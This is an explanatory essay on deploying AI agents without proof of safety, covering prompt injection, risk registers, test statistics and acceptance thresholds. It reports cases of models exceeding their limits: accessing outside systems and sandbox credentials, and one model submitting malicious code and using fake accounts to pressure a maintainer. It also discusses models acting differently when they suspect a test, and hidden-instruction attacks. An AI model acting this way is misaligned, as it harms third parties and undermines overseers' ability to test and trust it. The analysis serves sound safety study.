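# How organizations decide to deploy AI capabilities that cannot be made provably safe

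## Why some AI capabilities are released without proof that they are safe

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for its user. It reads the page on the screen, then clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes the user's task. More broadly, an "agent" is any AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, sending messages or buying things, as well as producing text. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

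People want browser agents because they take over tedious work. In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an "agent mode" that does this. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* gives the example of a user who hands the agent a recipe and asks it to find a grocery store, fill a cart with the ingredients and order them to the house. At work, the agent could read a team's old documents, research competitors and write a brief. It uses the browser much as its user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts, so anyone who gains control of the agent also gains much of the user's access.

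An outsider can try to gain that control by writing something the agent will read. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an AI system reads, to make it act against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system gives a language model a CV to score against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as one piece of text, and it may obey the candidate even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

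If a CV contains instructions that trick an AI scorer, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. A browser agent can do far more than a CV scorer and reads far more text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files among the things a hijacked agent could do. Firms know about this danger and still release browser agents without proof that they are safe.

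### What a proof would need

Engineers can prove that some software meets certain safety requirements. For example, the controller of a lift must never open the doors while the cabin is moving. That requirement is exact, and the controller receives only a limited range of signals from buttons and sensors. Because its program consists of rules that an engineer wrote, another engineer can work out what it will do with every combination of signals and show that none of them opens the doors at the wrong moment. Like every proof, this one relies on assumptions, including that the sensors work. It also requires a precise specification, a bounded set of inputs and a system whose behaviour people can derive, and a browser agent on the open web has none of these.

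The first difficulty is writing a specification precise enough to check a program against. The user with the recipe wants the agent to follow some of the text on the page, such as the quantities, and ignore any line that tells it to do something else. "Follow only what the user would want followed" is clear enough for a human assistant, but nobody can check a program against it because it doesn't specify which lines those are on every possible page. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, lists "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language model systems. It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Yet much of an agent's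 usefulness comes from its ability to act on vague orders, since spelling out every permitted step could take the user as much work as ordering the groceries themselves.

An agent's inputs are also an "effectively unbounded surface area", in OpenAI's words, because emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and any web page may reach it. Some of the people who write this material are looking for text that will get past the agent's defenses. David C points out that a filter for known bad phrases helps little because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI came to a similar view of more sophisticated filters. In its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare spotting a well-made attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

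Engineers do not write the rules that determine how a language model responds to text. Its responses depend on a vast number of numerical values adjusted during training, and no known method can predict from those values how it will respond to every possible input. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance concludes that this unpredictability makes security risks difficult to assess fully before deployment. Testing can show how often an agent fails on the cases tested, but not that it never fails.

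### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website inserts whatever title a visitor types in the search box directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a title may get the database to run it. This is called SQL injection, and David C notes that it has let attackers extract or alter entire databases through one innocent-looking field.

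The dependable remedy is the parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and separately sends the visitor's text as the value that fills it. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text only as something to look up. The guarantee holds even though visitors can type anything, because separating code from data makes every input harmless in the same way.

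A language model has no built-in mechanism that separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read. It receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Researchers have tried to add this separation by training models to prioritize the proper instructions, marking untrusted passages, or running detectors over incoming text. David C grants that these methods make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction that the technology itself does not contain. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that people who lack its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf.

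Developers can still guarantee some things about the system around the model. If an agent has no access to a bank account, for example, nothing it reads on a web page can cause it to move money out of that account. David C recommends deterministic safeguards like this, which are ordinary program rules that hold whatever the model produces. He also passes on a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Applying this strictly would make many attacks pointless, but it would also prevent an agent from buying groceries after reading a stranger's recipe. Firm guarantees therefore require limiting what an agent can do, which conflicts with firms' desire to sell agents that do a lot.

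### What OpenAI and the NCSC have concluded

On 8 December 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection attacks may well never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection attacks can be. On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. Both statements are expert forecasts rather than proofs. David C's argument concerns current language models, so it might not apply to a different design in the future.

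OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its Atlas agent. In one demonstration, a user with a malicious email in their inbox asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist similar attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It expects that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses will continue to reduce the risk, but admits that this process has no end. The admission is somewhat credible because it goes against the company's interest in selling the product. The prediction that the risk will keep falling doesn't go against that interest, so it needs separate evidence.

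The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. David C's account of the mechanism gives one reason to agree, since a person who falls for a scam can, unlike the model, still tell an employer's order from a stranger's letter. The comparison is more useful as a guide to design. Shadwell and Spânu of OpenAI liken the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker and some will succeed, so the employer caps the refunds.

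That post dates from March 2026 and assumes that some attacks will get through. OpenAI has since trained its GPT-5.6 model on attacks from an automated attacker and reports that the model became highly resistant to them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes higher failure rates when attacks come through outside content. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, an undated page of advice for users, still calls the problem "an evolving security challenge" and warns that the advice may not prevent every attack.

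The NCSC has held its position too. The joint guidance of May 2026 treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from their language models. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions, the NCSC issued interim advice while it worked on formal guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organizations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, since attackers can bypass them.

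OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser, which it scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, but kept the browsing capability. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* reports that a new ChatGPT desktop app with browsing abilities replaced Atlas, alongside a plugin for Chrome.

### Hazard, risk and acceptance

Once a firm stops requiring proof of safety, it has to judge how much danger a capability poses, which means separating hazard from risk, two terms that everyday speech tends to blur. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that is. An agent that reads strangers' text and has access to its user's email is a hazard. Risk is the likelihood that a hazard causes harm, combined with how severe that harm would be. The same agent poses a small risk when it compares hotel prices without logging in anywhere, and a much larger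 one when it sorts the inbox of a company's finance director.

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Suppose a firm makes its agent ask the user before sending any email. The hazard is still there, because the agent can still follow a hidden instruction. The residual risk is lower than the inherent risk because the user may notice the strange email and refuse, but it is not zero because users get tired of such requests and approve them unread. David C tells security teams and risk owners that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product they can buy will remove.

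Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite a stated residual risk. A firm that releases an agent without working out what could still go wrong takes the risk without accepting it in this sense, and no one can later check its reasoning.

### The choices open to a firm

A firm that cannot prove a capability safe can withhold it, which removes the risk but also gives up the benefit. David C advises this when a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, since the task may be a poor use for a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also advises organizations to ask whether they could do without the agent altogether, for instance by dropping a low-value process they had planned to automate.

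An organization can restrict what the capability does. The agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Atlas had a milder restriction, a logged-out mode in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, but it protected only users who chose it.

An organization can add safeguards without narrowing the capability's scope. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as a purchase. Shadwell and Spânu describe another OpenAI measure, which checks whether the assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, then either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transfer. Mascellino reports that the NCSC's August advice includes short-lived credentials, network connections that stay closed unless someone has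 approved them, and a way to stop the agent immediately.

An organization can release a capability to a few people before everyone else. An NCSC summary of the May guidance, which New Business republished, tells organizations to begin with "tightly bounded pilots" and widen the scope as confidence grows. OpenAI launched agent mode as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. This was a loose version of the idea, since anyone willing to pay could join.

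A company can also release a capability with warnings. OpenAI advised Atlas users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to handle their email however it saw fit. Following this advice makes users safer, but warnings do not fix the weakness, and they shift part of the work of managing it to people who cannot see the hidden text that exploits it. Most firms combine several approaches, as OpenAI did with Atlas, and each combination leaves a different residual risk that someone must judge.

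Developers face the same choice over the gravest hazards of their strongest models. These include misuse, in which a person gets a model's help with an act such as attacking a power grid, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. Developers cannot prove a model safe from these hazards, for much the same reasons. No exact rule separates dangerous help from ordinary teaching, since the same answer about network security can help a defender or an attacker, and no one can derive from a model's internal values what it will do in every situation. Tests are also harder to trust, because some AI systems have shown that they can hide their true capabilities, as the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns. The developer can still withhold the model, restrict it, add safeguards, release it to a few users or attach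 warnings, though a warning to users does little to protect other people whom a misused model would harm.

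## Measuring the risk that remains

A risk register is an organization's running list of the risks it has identified, with the safeguards and the person responsible for each. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could use methods from aviation and nuclear power to work out what belongs in such a list. Suppose a firm that sells a browser agent opens an entry about the agent's access to email. The firm and its figures are invented.

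### One entry from start to finish

The firm has to identify a hazard before it can estimate the risk. Campos and colleagues advise developers to start from published catalogues of AI risks, and to leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The firm finds prompt injection in these catalogues because it is well documented. To find hazards that nobody has described yet, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system cause harm without limiting themselves to a list of expected harms. The firm records the hazard that its agent reads text written by strangers while it has access to the user's inbox.

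Nobody can quantify the risk from that description, because it leaves out how people are harmed. The firm therefore writes scenarios that trace the path from hazard to harm in steps, so that it can estimate each step separately. In one scenario, an attacker emails a user a message containing a hidden instruction. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the message, follows the hidden instruction and forwards a password-reset link to the attacker, who takes over an account and steals money. The same hazard could lead to many other harms, so Campos and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most severe and most probable scenarios.

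The firm then estimates likelihood and severity. It expects the average user's agent to read two malicious emails a year. In the firm's tests, the agent follows the hidden instruction 5% of the time, and the firm estimates from fraud reports that a successful attack costs the victim $500. The inherent risk is 2 × 5% × $500, or $50 per user per year. The number of emails is less reliable than the 5% because the firm guessed it from past spam, and attackers may send more once agents are common.

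Next the firm adds a safeguard by requiring the agent to ask the user before it forwards anything. In trials, users refuse four out of five suspicious requests, so attacks now succeed 1% of the time and the residual risk is $10 per user per year. The firm records that figure along with the scenario, the safeguard, the source of each estimate and the risk owner, whom Campos and colleagues define as someone personally responsible for managing that risk.

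A developer assessing a catastrophic hazard follows the same steps with much less to measure. It can't count past cases of a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so it relies on proxies. Campos and colleagues propose asking a panel of experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The developer can then measure whether the model completes that task, but the link between the task and real attacks is still expert opinion.

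Often no one has worked out how a test result relates to the likelihood of an attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave teams of experts 16 hours with its Mythos 5.2 model on tasks that included one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model clearly saves experts time, but no one can tell from these figures how much more likely an attack has become.

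### Why the list never closes

The maker of an infusion pump can specify what the pump is for, who will operate it and in which wards, and its engineers can then work through what might go wrong. Risk management standards depend on a firm being able to define its product's intended use in this way. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most AI standards were written when each system did one narrow job. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, since what it can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software uses its output. Its developer also has to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

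Some failures also stay hidden until someone finds them by chance. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long texts. A developer might assume that a model can help with a weapon only through what it learned in training. That assumption is false if the model can read a stack of technical papers from its user, and the developer must then revise every estimate that relied on it.

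Incidents can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even an honestly kept incident register would have omitted the January case for about seven months, and Anthropic could run the later search only because it had kept the transcripts.

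Risk estimates are unstable when there is little history to base them on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models had acted this way. A few incidents were enough to change the rating because there was so little earlier experience to weigh them against. Each new model also starts with almost no record of its own, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

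### What a clean test can show

Suppose the invented firm trains a better version of its agent and runs 1,000 test attacks on it, all of which fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so after 1,000 failed attacks it is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95% of such 1,000-attack tests would include at least one success.

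The firm would need three million attacks, all unsuccessful, to lower the bound to one in a million. A single success among the 1,000 would raise it to about 0.47%.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble the attacks the agent will face. If the firm's 1,000 attacks are rewordings of thirty ideas, it has closer to thirty trials, and the bound is about 10%. If real attackers use ideas that the testers lacked, the bound doesn't apply to those attacks.

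### How small rates grow with repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The firm's clean test leaves open a success rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the attacker has about a 3% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 26% in a hundred and 95% in a thousand. The last figure matches the bound's 95% confidence level because both come from the same formula. After seeing 1,000 attacks fail, the firm still cannot rule out a rate at which the next 1,000 would very probably include a success.

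Readers need to know what a published attack success rate is a share of. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for attackers who adapt their prompt injections to the model when it acts as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, an attacker making 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, that chance is 0.41%.

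Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If an agent always fails on three tasks in every thousand and never fails on the rest, its average failure rate is 0.3%, but someone who attacks one randomly chosen task a thousand times still has only a 0.3% chance of success. Whenever some targets are easier to attack than others, repeated attempts on one randomly chosen target are less likely to succeed than the formula predicts from the average. A defender who notices the first fifty attempts and blocks the sender reduces the chance further. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the formula predicts, and can then send the message that worked to every other user. Successful attacks would then arrive in clusters, perhaps thousands in a day after months of none.

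### From a success rate to expected harm

The number of people harmed also depends on how many people use the agent. A simple estimate of expected harm multiplies the number of users by the number of attacks each user faces, the share of attacks that succeed and the average loss from a successful attack. The invented firm's figures show how a change in one of these factors can offset a change in another. The starting success rate is the 1% in the firm's register, and the better version is assumed to lower it to 0.1%.

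| Situation (invented figures) | Users | Attacks met per user per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1 million | 2 | 1% | $500 | $10 million |
| Better model | 1 million | 2 | 0.1% | $500 | $1 million |
| Better model, more users | 10 million | 2 | 0.1% | $500 | $10 million |
| Better model, more users, more attacks | 10 million | 4 | 0.1% | $500 | $20 million |

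The better model cuts the expected harm by 90%, but growth in the number of users cancels the gain. If attackers then double their efforts because the agent has become a more attractive target, the number of successful attacks rises to 40,000 a year, twice as many as at launch. The firm could still truthfully advertise an agent that is ten times as hard to hijack, and an individual user's expected loss would fall from $10 a year to $2. The risk would therefore be lower for each user but higher for all users combined.

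The average loss per successful attack may also change. People who hear that an agent has become safer may connect it to their bank accounts, which raises the potential loss from each successful attack. Expected harm also doesn't distinguish many small losses from a rare large one. An expected harm of $10 million a year could mean 20,000 thefts of $500 or a one-in-ten chance of a single $100 million disaster. A firm that could refund all the thefts might not survive the disaster.

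### Attackers adapt and tests wear out

A success rate describes how an agent fared against particular attackers, and it can get worse without any change to the agent if attackers get better tools. Software security offers a recent example. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla. Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. Grinstead says each round has left fewer and subtler flaws, but Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 by Mozilla's measures. A product that seems nearly free of flaws after one search may still have flaws that a better tool would find.

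Firms can test agents against attackers who adapt, as in the trials that Digital Applied describes. This gives stronger evidence than replaying a fixed list of known attacks, which an agent may resist only because its developer trained it on them. But the testers stop after a set number of attempts, and criminals with enough to gain can keep trying.

Capability tests become less useful when models get too good at them. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The tests did not establish one, and METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and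 a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgment may well be right, but it depends on the trend continuing and Anthropic's information being accurate, whereas a harder test would have provided direct evidence.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

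The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of the model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. It also comes from a different set of tests than the sandbox result, so neither result can be used to correct the other. But it does mean that testers saw very little of how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test.

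A hypothetical model might take outside credentials 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will measure a rate of about 2.6%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, the rate in use will be about 36%. A low measured rate could come from a safe model or from one like this, and more trials of the same kind would not help testers tell them apart.

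A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during AISI's own security tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

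Newer Claude models attacked less often in these recreations, and more often said they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters for deployment because the effects of better training should carry over to ordinary use, but good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test might not.

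Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real, because a model in use may make the same mistake with real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight. The 3.1% result is encouraging, particularly beside Mythos 5's 39%, but it would be stronger evidence about ordinary use if the model had not suspected a test.

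### Adding up unlike risks

The invented firm's entry gives its risk in dollars per year, but other entries in its register would not. Ziosi and colleagues mention deceptive content, help with cyberattacks and inequality worsened by biased outputs among the risks of advanced AI. Someone deciding on a release has to weigh all of them together, because the firm makes a single decision about whether to release the model. Ziosi and colleagues find unresolved problems at every stage of risk management, including estimating severity and likelihood and deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

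A firm's estimate of the remaining risk depends on how it defines risk. Ziosi and colleagues compare the definitions in two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A firm using the general definition could include expected sales in the same assessment as expected injuries. For advanced AI, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, which keeps the firm's gains out of its estimate of harm to other people.

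Harms also come in different units. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers might measure cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties. This works well within each category, but adding the two requires putting a price on a death, which can't be derived from statistics. Many organizations avoid the problem by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A near-certain nuisance and a remote catastrophe can then both score 5, even though few people would consider them equally serious.

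Developers often describe risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger of misaligned models into a series of claims. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To combine the two claims, a reader must turn each phrase into a number or rely on judgement. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.4% when "very unlikely" means 1%, and 2% when it means 5%. The report also covers other pathways to harm and concludes its section on misalignment with an overall assessment.

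Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, and thinks such judgements are right most of the time. But he describes them as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He also asks what higher number in the biological results would have changed Anthropic's decision.

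## Setting the level of acceptable risk

The invented firm's risk register now lists the residual risk of its browser agent as $10 per user per year. To decide whether to release the agent, the firm also needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is acceptable, and it needs to set that rule before it sees the figure.

### Why the rule has to come first

Suppose the firm has no rule. By the time the estimate arrives, its engineers have spent a year on the agent and its sales team has promised it to customers. A manager who sees an estimate of $10 can point out that people lose more than that to card fraud. If the estimate were $30, the manager could find another comparison that made it look small. The firm would therefore release the agent whatever the tests found.

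The rule has to specify the test as well as the limit. Suppose the firm will release the agent only if at most one attack in a trial of 200 succeeds, a rate of 0.5%. An agent with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, still has a 40% chance of passing by luck. If the firm can run the trial three times and keep the best result, that chance rises to 79%. To prevent this, the firm has to decide beforehand how many trials it will run and how it will combine their results.

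A company can still rewrite its rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers, including xAI. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final policy, published in August, had no such thresholds. This sequence doesn't show why xAI removed them, and the draft wasn't binding. But outsiders could notice the change only because xAI had published the draft.

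### Absolute limits on harm

The most direct criteria state how much harm is acceptable and how often. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 330 years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets the limit, so a manufacturer whose new aircraft is late and over budget cannot relax it. British nuclear regulation also has numerical limits on the risk of death.

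Nobody can fly a prototype for billions of hours to check such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft can land with either of two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation depends on accurate failure records for the parts and on keeping the two systems separate. AI developers have no comparable records for a language model. A developer can have a second model check the first, but the same text may cause both to fail, and multiplying their failure rates would then make the product look far safer than it is.

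Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider how such limits might work for advanced AI. In one of their examples, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They think the main advantage of such a rule is that it is more principled, because it limits the harm itself. It would apply to any model, whatever ability made the attack possible. A developer could also use similar rules to decide whether its next safety researcher should work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

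The main drawback of setting limits on risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. If experts' estimates of the added risk run from 0.01% to 5%, a limit of 1% doesn't determine whether a model is safe enough to release, and a developer that wants to release it can choose which experts to believe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set limits on risk, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They think that limits on risk should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates improve, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set them. One good reason to prefer regulators is that a developer that sets its own limit decides how much danger other people will bear for a product it profits from.

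Some developers have published part of such a limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. The xAI policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed has a similar threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither document gives the highest acceptable probability of such an incident, so the published figures are compatible with both a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-million chance.

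A complete limit also needs a unit of exposure. The FAA's limit is per flight-hour, so it allows more accidents as air traffic grows. The invented firm must likewise choose between limiting harm per user and limiting total harm. Its improved agent causes $2 of expected harm per user per year. With a limit of $5 per user per year, the firm could release the agent even after growth and extra attacks had raised the total from $10 million to $20 million. With a limit of $15 million on the total, it could not.

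### Capability thresholds

Most developers of advanced models instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards and serve as proxies for levels of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dates the policies containing these thresholds to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers use thresholds to decide when to withhold a model or stop developing it, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold.

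OpenAI's newer framework shows how a threshold works in practice. Its middle tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic technical background) create known threats. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that approximate this ability, and it decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached the tier. Some tests can help rule the ability out. A high score does not prove that the model has the ability, so OpenAI looks for further evidence, for example by having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

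The model then needs stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues list three aims for safeguards against misuse in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses alongside the newer document. The model should resist attempts to get around its restrictions, OpenAI should be able to detect harmful use, and it can restrict access to vetted users. OpenAI then assesses the residual risk and, if it is above the acceptable level, does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

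Developers can test a model's abilities before release, but not the likelihood of an attack. If they use a capability threshold to limit risk, the risk can rise above the limit without any change in the model's abilities. Suppose a developer accepts at most a 0.1% added chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion, and experts estimate that 200 criminal groups will attempt one. The model may then add no more than five in a million to each group's chance of success, because 200 × 0.000005 is 0.1%. The experts choose as the capability threshold a task that a model would have to complete to help a group that much. If the number of groups later doubles, a model just below the threshold could add almost 0.2%. Its test results would be the same as before, so it would trigger no new safeguards.

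Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out outside factors such as who the attackers are. Developers then struggle to justify how strong a safeguard should be, because they have not tied it to a particular way people get hurt. Nine of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in risk outside their own models.

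Capability thresholds are especially poorly suited to browser agents, because prompt injection exploits a weakness in the agent. Even an agent with limited capabilities can forward a password-reset link if it has access to an inbox, and a more capable one may be safer if its developer has trained it to resist hidden instructions. The invented firm would do better with a criterion based on attack success rates or losses. The twelve policies offer little help with this, since none sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

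### Marginal risk

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues explain this as a requirement that new systems introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. They also describe a related principle, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organization accept a new risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. A regulator that uses such a rule can make sure that new trains are no worse than the existing ones without having to say how many deaths a year are acceptable.

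AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this approach sensible in general and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the information needed to judge either one alone is often missing. For instance, an office that wants an agent to process invoices may never have counted how many fraudulent ones its staff pay, but it can still compare the agent with the staff on the same invoices.

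Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one. They add that developers should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The result depends on the baseline, and developers use several:

- human performance on the same task
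- the world at an earlier date, such as when only the models of 2023 were available
- a world in which the person has no AI model at all
- the company's own previous model
- competitors' models

OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons uses an early baseline, the tools available in 2021. The hypothetical firm could make its agent look good or bad by choosing a different baseline. Hidden instructions now succeed against the agent 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for its previous agent and 0.2% for a rival's. But that is twice the rate of a careful user, who falls for one malicious email in 2,000.

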